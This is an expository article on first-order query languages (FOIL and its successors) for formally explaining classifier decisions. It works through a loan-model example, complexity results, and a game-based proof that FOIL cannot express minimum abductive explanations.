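# First-order logics for explaining classifiers: FOIL, ExplAIner and their relatives

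## What does it mean to explain a classifier with formulas over partial instances?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as loan applications into accepted and rejected. Explainable AI is the study of how to tell people why a classifier made a particular decision. In formal explainable AI, a branch of this field, every explanation must carry a mathematical guarantee about the classifier's behaviour. FOIL, DT-FOIL, ExplAIner and Opt-FOIL are languages from this branch. In each of them, a user writes a question about a decision as a formula of first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists". The formula's variables range over partial instances, which are inputs where some features have a value and others have none.

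*Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) introduced FOIL, short for first-order interpretability logic, which is unrelated to Quinlan's rule learner of the same name. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to decision trees as DT-FOIL. *EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, July 2026) introduced ExplAIner and its companion Opt-FOIL, extending the approach to every classifier with yes/no features on which two basic checks take little computation.

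### Why a query language

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, imagine a journal that uses a machine-learning system to decide which papers to accept. An author whose paper was rejected asks why. The editor might reply that the paper would have been accepted with a better motivation and at least two fewer formulas, that the system rejects any paper of more than ten pages set in less than 11-point type, or that it accepts only one in twenty of the papers that cite nothing from the journal. All three replies can be true of the same rejection, but they answer different questions (what would have changed the verdict, what sufficed for it, and how probable it was). Researchers have tended to give each question its own definition and algorithm.

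No kind of explanation has proved best for every purpose. Even within one kind, a single decision can have many explanations, and *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) names choosing which one to show the user as a challenge for the field. Database research usually handles a growing number of tasks with a declarative language, in which users state what they want and the system works out how to get it. In the ExplAIner preprint, Arenas and colleagues propose treating a classifier the same way, as an object that users query, with each notion of explanation a fixed query. In a session sketched in the FOIL paper, a user loads a bank's loan model, asks whether it would accept anybody who is married and has no children, and gets the answer yes.

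A logic helps most when a request combines several notions of explanation. In *A data management approach to explainable AI*, a set of talk slides, Arenas asks for an explanation that two accepted applicants share, and for one that explains the first acceptance but not the second. If each notion has its own algorithm, every such request needs new code, whereas a logic can express it with "and" or "not". However, the evaluation procedure must handle every query that the grammar allows, and much of the work on these languages goes into keeping the grammar small enough for this to be feasible.

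The most popular explanation tools offer no guarantees about their explanations. One of them, SHAP, scores each feature's importance using the Shapley value from game theory. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) present a small decision tree and an input for which one feature alone fixes the prediction. That feature's exact SHAP score is 0, while a feature with no bearing on the prediction scores −0.5. They find the same fault in regression models, including continuous ones, so it doesn't arise only because SHAP averages the tree's class labels (0, 1, 4 and 7) as if they were quantities. These constructed examples prove that SHAP scores can mislead, but they don't show how often this happens.

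### A loan model with four features

A Boolean model of dimension n is a function that assigns 1 (accept) or 0 (reject) to every combination of n yes/no features. Each combination is called an instance. The running example is a loan model of dimension 4. Feature x1 records whether the applicant has a steady income, x2 whether she owns a home, x3 whether she has no debts, and x4 whether she has a guarantor. The model accepts an applicant if and only if she has a steady income and either owns a home or has both no debts and a guarantor, which we write as x1 = 1 and (x2 = 1 or x3 = x4 = 1).

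The model can be written as a decision tree with five leaves. The root tests x1 and rejects if x1 = 0. If x1 = 1, the tree tests x2 and accepts if x2 = 1. If x2 = 0, it tests x3 and rejects if x3 = 0. If x3 = 1, it tests x4, accepting if x4 = 1 and rejecting if x4 = 0. Of the 2⁴ = 16 instances, the model accepts five: the four with an income and a home, and (1,0,1,1). The applicant whose acceptance needs explaining is (1,1,1,1), who has all four features.

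In a partial instance, each feature is 0, 1 or undefined (written ⊥), so four features give 3⁴ = 81 partial instances, including the 16 full ones. A 0 for the second feature means that the applicant owns no home, while ⊥ means that home ownership is unspecified. A completion replaces every ⊥ with 0 or 1. For example, (1,⊥,1,⊥) has four completions, and the model accepts all of them except (1,0,1,0).

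Two orders compare partial instances. Subsumption, written e ⊆ e', holds when e' agrees with e on every feature that e defines, so (1,⊥,⊥,⊥) ⊆ (1,⊥,1,⊥) ⊆ (1,0,1,1). Many pairs, such as (1,⊥,⊥,⊥) and (⊥,1,1,⊥), are incomparable under subsumption. The level order, written e ≼ e', holds when e defines at most as many features as e'. Any two partial instances are therefore comparable under it. For example, (1,⊥,⊥,⊥) ≼ (⊥,1,1,⊥). In dimension 4, there are 1, 8, 24, 32 and 16 partial instances with zero, one, two, three and four defined features, respectively. The strict versions of the two orders are ⊂ and ≺.

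Variables range over partial instances because an explanation is usually a set of features with their values, which is exactly what a partial instance encodes. The phrase "for every partial instance" therefore covers all such sets, which makes the languages expressive but their queries hard to evaluate. With 100 features there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ partial instances, too many for any procedure to list. The FOIL paper therefore uses the full collection to define what a formula means, and identifies the technical difficulty as answering queries without building that collection.

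The restriction to yes/no features can be a problem when features are numeric. One can cut a feature such as age into intervals and encode each interval with yes/no features, but in his 2023 tutorial *Logic for Explainable AI*, Darwiche mentions random forests whose variables have thousands of values after such cutting. He therefore uses many-valued variables.

### What was enough for the decision

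A weak abductive explanation is a part of the instance that fixes the decision, whatever values the other features take. Formally, e₁ is a weak abductive explanation for the instance e on the model M if e₁ ⊆ e and M(e₂) = M(e) for every completion e₂ of e₁. The applicant (1,1,1,1) has 16 parts, one for each set of features, five of which qualify: (1,1,⊥,⊥), (1,1,1,⊥), (1,1,⊥,1), (1,⊥,1,1) and (1,1,1,1) itself. The whole instance always qualifies, so a user learns little from the weak notion alone.

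An abductive explanation is a weak abductive explanation from which no feature can be dropped. Two of the five weak ones meet this condition. The first is (1,1,⊥,⊥), income and a home. Dropping the home leaves (1,⊥,⊥,⊥), which has the rejected completion (1,0,0,0), and dropping the income leaves (⊥,1,⊥,⊥), which has the rejected completion (0,1,0,0). The second is (1,⊥,1,1), income with no debts and a guarantor. A minimum abductive explanation is a weak one with the fewest defined features. Here only (1,1,⊥,⊥) qualifies, because it defines two features and the other defines three. "Minimal" thus refers to subsumption and "minimum" to the level order. The distinction matters because FOIL can express only one of the two notions.

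The distinction also matters for algorithms. As Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) point out in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, adding features to a weak abductive explanation always gives another weak abductive explanation, so we can test whether one is subset-minimal by trying to remove its features one at a time. A simple procedure therefore finds a subset-minimal explanation. It starts from the full instance, tries dropping each feature in turn, and leaves it out if the remaining features still guarantee the decision. On (1,1,1,1), the order x1, x2, x3, x4 drops only x2 and gives (1,⊥,1,1), while the reverse order drops x4 and x3 and gives (1,1,⊥,⊥). Each run takes four checks, but neither shows whether a different set of features would give a smaller explanation. Finding a minimum explanation is NP-hard (a term explained below) even for decision trees,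 a result that Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, attribute to Barceló and colleagues.

The term "sufficient reason" has two meanings in the older papers. Barceló and colleagues use it for any weak abductive explanation, while Darwiche uses it only for a subset-minimal one, which other authors call a prime implicant explanation or PI-explanation.

Darwiche reproduces an example that shows how strong the guarantee is. A neural network distinguishes 256-pixel images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. For one image of a 0, three white pixels form an abductive explanation, so the network will classify any image as a 0 if those three pixels are white, even if the image looks nothing like a digit. This is useful to know about the network, but critics object that in other cases a guarantee over all conceivable inputs can force an explanation to include too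 many features to be informative. Probabilistic variants, which require only that the decision hold with a given probability, are a response to this problem.

### What would have changed it

Abductive explanations address the question "why?", while contrastive explanations address "why not the other outcome?". A part of the instance is a weak contrastive explanation if some change to the remaining features flips the decision. This happens exactly when the part does not fix the decision, so the weak contrastive explanations for (1,1,1,1) are the eleven parts that are not weak abductive explanations. They include (⊥,⊥,⊥,⊥), which keeps no features and is again uninformative, so the interesting ones are the largest.

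A contrastive explanation, then, is a weak one to which no further feature of the instance can be added. The applicant has three:

- (⊥,1,1,1), where losing the income leads to rejection;
- (1,⊥,⊥,1), where losing the home and running up debts does;
- (1,⊥,1,⊥), where losing the home and the guarantor does.

A maximum contrastive explanation keeps as many features as possible, and only (⊥,1,1,1) does so. Most papers outside the FOIL line list the features to change instead of the features to keep, and look for the smallest such sets. Létoffé and colleagues do this, so they write the same three explanations as {1}, {2,3} and {2,4} and call them "minimal" instead of "maximal".

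In that notation, the abductive explanations are the feature sets {1,2} and {1,3,4}. Any change that flips the decision must alter at least one feature in each set, because leaving either set unchanged guarantees the same decision. The minimal sets that share a feature with both are {1}, {2,3} and {2,4}, which are exactly the contrastive explanations. Conversely, the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation are {1,2} and {1,3,4}. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derives this duality from a known fact about inconsistent sets of constraints, and algorithms that enumerate explanations rely on the duality.

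Two further notions each return a full instance, chosen by its Hamming distance from the original, which is the number of features that differ. The minimum change required is the nearest instance with a different decision. For (1,1,1,1), this is (0,1,1,1), one flip away. The maximum change allowed is the farthest instance with the same decision. Here it is (1,1,0,0), two flips away, the applicant who keeps only her income and her home. The classifier rejects every instance three or four flips away.

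The maximum change allowed is the distance to the farthest instance that receives the same decision, so it does not measure how many features are irrelevant. An abductive explanation requires that all completions keep the decision. For the rejected applicant (0,1,1,1), lack of income alone explains the rejection, so the other three features may vary freely. Yet flipping all four features, including income, gives (1,0,0,0), which the model also rejects. Arenas and colleagues found the same effect in 2023 with decision trees of 500 leaves for recognising handwritten digits. Inverting every pixel of one image of an 8 left its classification unchanged, while adding one white pixel to an image of a 3 was enough to change its classification.

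### Which features mattered

A user may want to know whether a particular feature, perhaps a sensitive one, played a part in a decision. A feature is necessary for a decision if it occurs in every abductive explanation and relevant if it occurs in at least one. For (1,1,1,1), the income x1 is necessary and all four features are relevant. Both properties can differ between decisions of the same model. For the applicant (1,1,0,0), the only abductive explanation is (1,1,⊥,⊥), so debts and guarantor are irrelevant to her acceptance. The FOIL family represents a feature by a partial instance in which only that feature is defined, such as (1,⊥,⊥,⊥) for x1.

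Necessity is much easier to test than relevance. Huang and colleagues show that a feature is necessary exactly when the rest of the instance fails to guarantee the decision. With yes/no features, one can test this by flipping the feature and running the model again. Flipping x1 leads to rejection and flipping x2 does not, so x1 is necessary and x2 is not. The test takes little computation for any model that one can run, and Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, confirm that necessity can be detected efficiently in neural networks. Relevance has no such shortcut in general. It is easy to test for decision trees, but Huang and colleagues prove that testing it is NP-hard for monotonic classifiers such as the loan model, in which raising a feature's value can never lower the outcome.

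One notion, the determinant feature set, concerns the model as a whole. It is a set of features whose values determine the model's decision on every instance. The loan model's only determinant feature set contains all four features, because changing any one of them changes the decision for at least one applicant.

### Four ways to write the model down

All these definitions treat a model as a function and ignore its form, but how hard a query is to answer depends heavily on that form. For example, checking whether a model accepts any instance is easy if the model is a propositional formula in disjunctive normal form (an "or" of "and"s). If the formula is in conjunctive normal form (an "and" of "or"s), this is the satisfiability problem, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

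A decision tree tests one feature at each inner node, never tests the same feature twice on a path, and ends in leaves that accept or reject. A binary decision diagram also tests one feature at each inner node but lets branches merge, and it is called free if no path repeats a test. An ordered binary decision diagram (OBDD) tests features in the same order along every path. Merging the loan tree's two accepting leaves into one and its three rejecting leaves into another gives an OBDD with the order x1, x2, x3, x4. Some OBDDs have no decision tree of comparable size, and the reverse also holds.

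A d-DNNF circuit (deterministic decomposable negation normal form) combines features with "and", "or" and "not" under three conditions. Negation applies only to single features, the inputs of an "and" share no features, and no instance makes two inputs of an "or" true at once. The formula x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ (x3 ∧ x4)) breaks the last condition, because (1,1,1,1) satisfies both sides of the "or". The equivalent formula x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ (¬x2 ∧ x3 ∧ x4)) meets all three. These conditions make it possible to count the accepted completions of a partial instance in a single pass by multiplying at each "and" and adding at each "or".

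A perceptron gives each feature a weight and accepts when the weights of the features that equal 1 add up to at least a threshold. Weights 3, 2, 1 and 1 with threshold 5 reproduce the loan model. Perceptrons can represent only linear boundaries, so there are many functions they cannot compute. A multilayer perceptron, the basic form of neural network, stacks these units in layers and does not have this limit.

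### What counts as affordable

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the computation they require grows with the size of the input. P contains the yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time. "Does this decision tree have a weak abductive explanation with at most k features for this applicant?" is in NP because the explanation is such a proof. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has such a proof. "Does this neural network accept all completions of this partial instance?" is in coNP because one rejected completion proves that the answer is no. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it is also in the class.

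An NP oracle is an imaginary subroutine that answers any NP question in one step. Adding this oracle to NP gives Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Adding an oracle for Σ₂ᵖ to NP gives the third level, and so on. Each level adds an alternation between "there is" and "for all". Most complexity theorists believe that every level contains problems that the level below does not. Barceló and colleagues show how the form of the model can change a question's complexity class.

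| Question | Free decision diagrams, including trees | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this part fix the decision? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Can at most k flips change the decision? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Do at most k features fix the decision? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

The bottom row means that some small part of the instance is enough to fix the decision, however the rest is completed. Checking all the completions is easy for a decision tree, which leaves only the search for the part, but both the search and the check are hard for a neural network.

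Evaluating a query takes two inputs, the query itself and the model with its instances, and it makes sense to measure them separately. Data complexity measures how the computation needed to evaluate a fixed query grows with the size of the model and the instances. It suits this setting because each notion of explanation is one short formula that is applied to many models.

On this measure, polynomial time would be ideal. But unless P = NP, a language limited to polynomial-time queries could not express minimum abductive explanations, even for decision trees. In the ExplAIner preprint, Arenas and colleagues therefore also accept Pᴺᴾ, polynomial time with polynomially many calls to an NP oracle. In practice, a SAT solver replaces the oracle. It looks for an assignment that makes a propositional formula true. This problem is NP-complete, so any NP problem can be translated into it. A SAT solver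 can still need exponential time on some formulas, but decades of engineering have made such cases rarer than the theory suggests, and researchers already use SAT solvers to compute explanations for several kinds of model. Some queries need only a fixed number of calls regardless of the model's size, which places them in the still smaller Boolean hierarchy. But under standard assumptions, a Σ₂ᵖ-hard query cannot be answered in polynomial time even with polynomially many calls.

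The argument for accepting SAT calls is partly that the inputs are small by database standards, since the tree-based models common in formal explainability are mostly of moderate size. This reasoning does not apply to large neural networks, for which even checking a proposed abductive explanation is coNP-complete.

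## What can FOIL express, and what can it not?

FOIL is first-order logic with two predicates. Pos(x) is true if x is a full instance that the model accepts, and x ⊆ y is the subsumption order. Users build formulas from these predicates with ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or"), ¬ ("not"), → ("if … then"), ↔ ("if and only if") and the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"). FOIL doesn't need a separate predicate for equality, because x = y means the same as x ⊆ y ∧ y ⊆ x.

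A formula gets its meaning from a structure, which consists of a domain of objects and a record of which objects satisfy each predicate. For a model of dimension n, the domain contains all 3ⁿ partial instances, so the loan model's domain has 81 objects. Pos holds for five of them, the accepted applicants, and ⊆ holds for 625 of the 6,561 ordered pairs. Quantifiers range over the whole domain, so "∀y" means "for each of the 81 partial instances y".

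The structure only defines what formulas mean, and no program should build it. A program can decide whether the loan tree accepts anybody by checking the tree's five leaves for an accepting one. The structure depends only on which instances the model accepts, so a formula has the same truth value for the loan tree, the OBDD and the perceptron.

### From two predicates to abductive explanations

The formula ∃x Pos(x) asks whether the model accepts anybody. One might expect ∃x ¬Pos(x) to ask whether it rejects anybody, but this formula is true of every model, because Pos is false for any partial instance with an undefined feature. We first need a way to say that an instance is full:

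Full(x) := ∀y (x ⊆ y → y ⊆ x)

This says that nothing properly extends x. The correct question about rejection is then ∃x (Full(x) ∧ ¬Pos(x)).

The definition of Full needs a universal quantifier. A formula that uses only existential quantifiers, none of them under a negation, stays true when the structure grows, because the old witnesses are still there. In dimension 1, the partial instance (0) is full. If we add a second feature and leave it undefined, (0) becomes (0,⊥), which is not full. Every such existential formula that was true of (0) is still true of (0,⊥), so none can define fullness.

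Two further formulas describe all completions of a partial instance at once. AllPos(x) is true if the model accepts every completion of x:

AllPos(x) := ∀z (Full(z) → (x ⊆ z → Pos(z)))

AllNeg(x) is true if the model rejects every completion of x. Its formula is the same except that ¬Pos(z) replaces Pos(z).

In the loan model, AllPos is true of (1,1,⊥,⊥), because an applicant with an income and a home gets the loan whatever her other features are. AllNeg is true of (0,⊥,⊥,⊥), because nobody without an income gets the loan. Neither is true of (1,⊥,⊥,⊥), so AllNeg is not the negation of AllPos. Of the 81 partial instances, 11 satisfy AllPos, 37 satisfy AllNeg and 33 satisfy neither, because the decision depends on their undefined features.

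With these formulas, the definition of a weak abductive explanation translates almost word for word. In the ExplAIner preprint, Arenas and colleagues write it as follows, where x is the instance and y the proposed explanation:

wAXp(x,y) := Full(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ (Pos(x) → AllPos(y)) ∧ (¬Pos(x) → AllNeg(y))

To obtain abductive explanations, we add that no smaller part of y would do. Writing z ⊂ y for z ⊆ y ∧ ¬(y ⊆ z), the formula is

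AXp(x,y) := wAXp(x,y) ∧ ∀z (z ⊂ y → ¬wAXp(x,z))

Take x = (1,1,1,1) and y = (1,⊥,1,1). The instance x is full, y is part of it, and the model accepts x, so wAXp requires AllPos(y). The model accepts both completions of y, (1,0,1,1) and (1,1,1,1), so wAXp(x,y) is true. For AXp, the variable z ranges over all 81 partial instances, but the condition z ⊂ y leaves only the seven proper parts of y. The three largest are (⊥,⊥,1,1), (1,⊥,⊥,1) and (1,⊥,1,⊥), which have the rejected completions (0,0,1,1), (1,0,0,1) and (1,0,1,0) respectively. Each of the other four is part of one of these three, so it has a rejected completion too. AXp(x,y) is therefore true. The table gives the values for four parts of the same applicant.

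| y | wAXp(x,y) | AXp(x,y) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,⊥,⊥) | true | true | Dropping either feature allows a rejection |
| (1,⊥,1,1) | true | true | Dropping any of the three features allows a rejection |
| (1,1,1,⊥) | true | false | (1,1,⊥,⊥) is a smaller explanation |
| (1,⊥,1,⊥) | false | false | The model rejects (1,0,1,0) |

Contrastive explanations follow the same pattern. A part y of x is a weak contrastive explanation if it does not determine the decision, written wCXp(x,y) := Full(x) ∧ y ⊆ x ∧ ¬wAXp(x,y). A contrastive explanation is a weak contrastive explanation of x that is not properly contained in another.

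These formulas are easy to combine. The formula wAXp(u,y) ∧ wAXp(v,y) holds when y is a weak explanation for both applicants u and v. With u = (1,1,1,1) and v = (1,0,1,1), the only such y is (1,⊥,1,1), since v owns no home. Negating the second half gives wAXp(u,y) ∧ ¬wAXp(v,y), which holds when y is a weak explanation for u but not for v. One such y is (1,1,⊥,⊥). These are the two requests from Arenas's slides.

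### Free variables as parameters

A variable that no quantifier binds is free, and the user supplies its value. In AXp(x,y), the free variables stand for the applicant and the explanation, but they can also carry other information that FOIL cannot express.

FOIL has no names for individual features or for the values 0 and 1. If we renumber the features, or swap 0 and 1 throughout one feature, the order ⊆ stays the same. A formula can pick out a feature by its role in the model, but it cannot refer to "home ownership" by name. To specify such a feature, the user passes a partial instance as a parameter. For example, the FOIL paper's bank query about applicants who are married and have no children is written ∃x (Pos(x) ∧ u ⊆ x). The user sets u to (⊥,⊥,⊥,⊥,0,1,⊥), where the fifth feature records children and the sixth records marriage.

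The same device lets users check a model for bias. Some features, such as gender or age, are protected, meaning that a decision should not depend on them. Arenas and colleagues take over a definition from Darwiche and Auguste Hirth, on which a decision is biased if changing only protected features would reverse it. The query must therefore compare two instances on the unprotected features and ignore the rest. Let S be the set of unprotected features. The user passes S as two partial instances, u with every feature in S set to 0, and v with every feature in S set to 1. The comparison is then

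Match(x,y,u,v) := ∀z ((z ⊆ u ∨ z ⊆ v) → (z ⊆ x ↔ z ⊆ y))

Suppose home ownership, x2, is protected in the loan model. Then S contains features 1, 3 and 4, so u = (0,⊥,0,0) and v = (1,⊥,1,1). One part of u is (0,⊥,⊥,⊥), which lies below x exactly when x has no steady income. Match requires this part to lie below both x and y or neither, so x and y must agree on whether the first feature is 0. Likewise, the part (1,⊥,⊥,⊥) of v makes them agree on whether it is 1, and other parts of u and v make them agree on features 3 and 4. No part of u or v defines x2, so x and y may differ on home ownership.

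The bias query asks for a matching instance with the opposite decision:

BiasedDecision(x,u,v) := Full(x) ∧ ∃y (Full(y) ∧ Match(x,y,u,v) ∧ (Pos(x) ↔ ¬Pos(y)))

For (1,1,1,1), the only other matching instance is (1,0,1,1), which the model also accepts, so this decision is not biased. The applicant (1,1,0,0) also gets the loan, but (1,0,0,0) does not, so her acceptance depended on her home and counts as biased. Six of the 16 decisions are biased in this sense. Prefixing the formula with ∃x gives a query about the whole model, which is true if the model makes any biased decision.

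The FOIL paper offers this query only as an example and notes that the definition misses many other forms of unfairness. For instance, a bank could ignore gender and still discriminate by using a feature closely correlated with gender. The query would not detect this bias because it changes only gender and keeps that feature fixed.

### Features that determine every decision

Some questions concern single features without naming one. In the appendix to the 2023 paper, Arenas and colleagues define the partial instances with no defined feature and with exactly one:

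L0(x) := ∀y (x ⊆ y)

L1(x) := ∃y (L0(y) ∧ y ⊂ x ∧ ¬∃z (y ⊂ z ∧ z ⊂ x))

Only (⊥,…,⊥) lies below every partial instance, so only it satisfies L0. L1 holds for the partial instances one step above it, which specify exactly one feature. The loan model has eight of these, one for each feature and value. With L1, FOIL can express both notions of feature importance from the previous section. A feature y is necessary for the decision on a full instance x if L1(y) ∧ ∀z (wAXp(x,z) → y ⊆ z), and relevant if L1(y) ∧ ∃z (AXp(x,z) ∧ y ⊆ z).

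To define determinant feature sets in FOIL, we need to say that two partial instances define the same features, possibly with different values. The first step is to recognise the two values of one feature. Two partial instances u and v are opposite, written Opp(u,v), if both satisfy L1 and no partial instance extends both. (1,⊥,⊥,⊥) and (0,⊥,⊥,⊥) are opposite, while (1,⊥,⊥,⊥) and (⊥,0,⊥,⊥) are not, because (1,0,⊥,⊥) extends both. The formula for "same undefined features", SUF, then checks each opposite pair. The 2023 paper spells out five cases, which amount to

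SUF(x,y) := ∀u ∀v (Opp(u,v) → ((u ⊆ x ∨ v ⊆ x) ↔ (u ⊆ y ∨ v ⊆ y)))

In words, x defines a feature exactly when y does. The determinant feature set query follows:

DFS(x) := ∀y (SUF(x,y) → (AllPos(y) ∨ AllNeg(y)))

Whether DFS(x) is true depends only on which features x defines, because the formula quantifies over all assignments of values to them. For example, x = (1,1,1,⊥) defines the first three features of the loan model. AllPos(x) is true, but DFS(x) is false because y = (1,0,1,⊥) defines the same features and has one accepted and one rejected completion. All 16 full instances satisfy DFS because each defines all four features, which form the loan model's only determinant set.

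To ask for a minimal determinant set, we add ∀y (y ⊂ x → ¬DFS(y)), as we did for abductive explanations. Each model has exactly one such set, which consists of the features the model depends on. A model depends on a feature if two instances that differ only in that feature receive different decisions. Every determinant set must contain each such feature, because otherwise the two instances would agree on the whole set and still receive different decisions.

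The features that the model depends on are also sufficient. If two instances agree on all of them, one can be turned into the other by flipping the features where they differ, one at a time. The model does not depend on any of the flipped features, so the decision stays the same throughout. The set of features that the model depends on is therefore determinant, and every other determinant set contains it. If the bank added a fifth feature that its model did not depend on, the minimal set would still be the original four.

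*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) contrasts the single minimal set of features for a whole model with the minimal abductive explanations for a single instance, whose number can grow in proportion to 2ⁿ/√n for n features. For example, a model might accept if at least 10 of its 20 features are 1. If all 20 are 1 in an instance, any 10 of them guarantee the decision and no 9 do, so the instance has 184,756 minimal abductive explanations.

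The minimal determinant set lies inside every other determinant set, so it is also the smallest, and FOIL can find it without comparing sizes. Arenas and colleagues computed this set for one of their 500-leaf trees, which recognises the handwritten digit 1. It consisted of pixels around the centre of the image, so cropping the borders would not change any of the tree's decisions.

### Why FOIL cannot find the smallest explanation

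Neither of the applicant's two abductive explanations, (1,1,⊥,⊥) and (1,⊥,1,1), is part of the other, so ⊆ does not directly show which is smaller. The ExplAIner preprint, which Arenas and colleagues first published in 2023, proves that there is no FOIL formula mAXp(x,y), however complicated, that is true, for every decision tree and every instance x, exactly when y is a minimum abductive explanation for x.

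The proof uses a formula's quantifier rank, which is the greatest number of quantifiers nested inside one another. Full has rank 1. AllPos has rank 2 because it uses Full inside its own quantifier. wAXp also has rank 2, since its parts are not nested inside one another. AXp adds one quantifier around wAXp, so it has rank 3. Every formula has a finite rank, and for each k the proof constructs two decision trees that no formula of rank k can distinguish, although the same candidate is a minimum explanation in one tree and not in the other.

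#### A game for comparing structures

The Ehrenfeucht-Fraïssé game, a standard tool of mathematical logic, tests whether formulas of a given rank can distinguish two structures. Two players, Spoiler and Duplicator, play for k rounds. In each round, Spoiler picks an object from either structure, and Duplicator answers with an object from the other. Duplicator wins if the objects picked in one structure stand in the same relations as their counterparts in the other. In FOIL, this means each picked object is accepted exactly when its counterpart is, and one picked object lies below another exactly when their counterparts do.

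For example, Spoiler wins in two rounds when the game is played on the partial instances of dimensions 1 and 2, using only ⊆. Spoiler first picks (1,⊥) in dimension 2, which has something below it and something above it. Duplicator must answer with (⊥), (0) or (1). If Duplicator picks (⊥), Spoiler picks (⊥,⊥), and Duplicator loses because nothing lies below (⊥). If Duplicator picks (0) or (1), Spoiler picks (1,1), and Duplicator loses because nothing lies above a full instance. The corresponding formula, ∃x (∃y y ⊂ x ∧ ∃z x ⊂ z), has rank 2 and is true in dimension 2 but false in dimension 1.

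In general, Spoiler's moves correspond to quantifiers. Suppose that ∃z φ(z) is true in the first structure and false in the second. Spoiler picks an object that makes φ true in the first, and whatever Duplicator picks in the second makes φ false. The structures now differ on φ, whose quantifiers are nested one level less deeply. For a universal formula, Spoiler picks a counterexample in the structure where the formula is false. If the original formula has rank k, then after at most k rounds the structures differ on a formula without quantifiers, and Duplicator has lost. So if Duplicator can always survive k rounds, no formula of rank k distinguishes the structures. The players can also start with some objects already matched, such as an instance and a proposed explanation, and the result then covers formulas with free variables for those objects.

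#### Two blocks of features

Let T(a,b) be a decision tree with a + b features that accepts an instance if the first a features are all 1 or the last b features are all 1. The tree tests the first a features one by one and accepts if they are all 1. At the first 0, it moves on to the last b features and tests them the same way. The loan model behaves like T(1,2) on applicants with a steady income, because it accepts those who either have a home or have no debts and a guarantor.

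The instance with every feature equal to 1 has only two abductive explanations, the whole first block and the whole second block. If a part omits a feature from each block, the classifier rejects a completion in which those two features are 0. Both blocks are minimum explanations if a = b, but only the first block is if b = a + 1.

For formulas of rank k, set N = 3ᵏ and compare T(N,N) with T(N,N+1). For the all-1 instance, the explanation consisting of the second block is minimum in T(N,N) but not in T(N,N+1). It remains to show that Duplicator can survive k rounds.

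Duplicator sorts the features into groups, with two features in the same group if they lie in the same block and every object so far gives them the same value. At the start, each block forms one group, because the all-1 instance gives every feature the value 1 and the explanation either defines the whole block or leaves it undefined. The first block has N features in both trees, while the second has N in one tree and N + 1 in the other.

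With r rounds left, Duplicator makes sure that matched groups in the two trees either have the same size or both have at least 3ʳ features. This is true at the start, when r = k, because N and N + 1 are both at least 3ᵏ.

Each partial instance Spoiler picks splits every group into three parts: the features it sets to 0, those it sets to 1 and those it leaves undefined. Duplicator then has to split the matching group in the other tree. If the two groups have the same size, Duplicator copies the sizes of the three parts. If both have at least 3ʳ features, Duplicator copies the size of any part with fewer than 3ʳ⁻¹ features and gives every other part at least 3ʳ⁻¹. Duplicator's group has enough features for this, because the split requires at most 3 × 3ʳ⁻¹ = 3ʳ. Duplicator adds any leftover features to a part with at least 3ʳ⁻¹ features. There is always such a part, because three smaller parts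 could not add up to 3ʳ.

For example, suppose two rounds remain and the groups have 10 and 9 features. Spoiler sets two of the ten features to 0 and seven to 1, and leaves one undefined. Duplicator also sets two features to 0 and leaves one undefined, then sets the remaining six to 1. The groups of seven and six differ in size, but both have at least three features, which is enough with one round left.

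When no rounds are left, matched groups have the same size or both have at least 3⁰ = 1 feature, so a group is empty in one tree exactly when its counterpart is empty in the other. Pos and ⊆ depend only on which groups are empty. One object lies below another if no feature has a defined value in the first and a different or undefined value in the second. The tree accepts an object if no feature is undefined and one of the blocks contains only 1s. Pos and ⊆ therefore agree across the two trees, and Duplicator wins.

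Every formula of rank k therefore gives the same answer for both trees, but the correct answers differ. This holds for any k, so no FOIL formula defines minimum abductive explanations. For rank 3, the rank of AXp, blocks of 27 and 28 features are enough. The larger tree, T(27,28), has only 55 features and 783 inner nodes.

The proof in both the 2023 paper and the ExplAIner preprint needs some repair. Arenas and colleagues choose blocks of 2ᵏ and 2ᵏ + 1 features, although their own lemma requires at least 3ᵏ. They also check acceptance one block at a time, without ensuring that Duplicator answers a full instance with a full one. Choosing larger blocks and tracking the groups in both blocks together, as above, avoids both problems, and the theorem holds.

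### How far the theorem reaches

The difficulty of comparing sizes also affects other notions. The trees T(N,N) and T(N,N+1) rule out a formula for the maximum change allowed. Flipping the whole first block of the all-1 instance gives an accepted instance. In T(N,N), no accepted instance is farther away, but in T(N,N+1), flipping the larger second block instead gives one that is. A similar argument uses trees that reject an instance when either block is all 0s. Getting the all-1 instance rejected requires flipping a whole block, so the nearest rejected instance comes from flipping the smaller one. Duplicator's strategy works for these trees too, which rules out formulas for the minimum change required and for maximum contrastive explanations, which here keep everything except the smaller block.

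The theorem holds because FOIL cannot compare the sizes of two sets of features when neither contains the other. The difficulty of finding minimum explanations is not the cause, since FOIL can express questions about decision trees that are much harder to answer, as the next section shows. The proof needs only decision trees, not more complicated models. The later languages add the level order ≼ so that they can compare sizes. SHAP scores require more than this, because they involve counting accepted completions.

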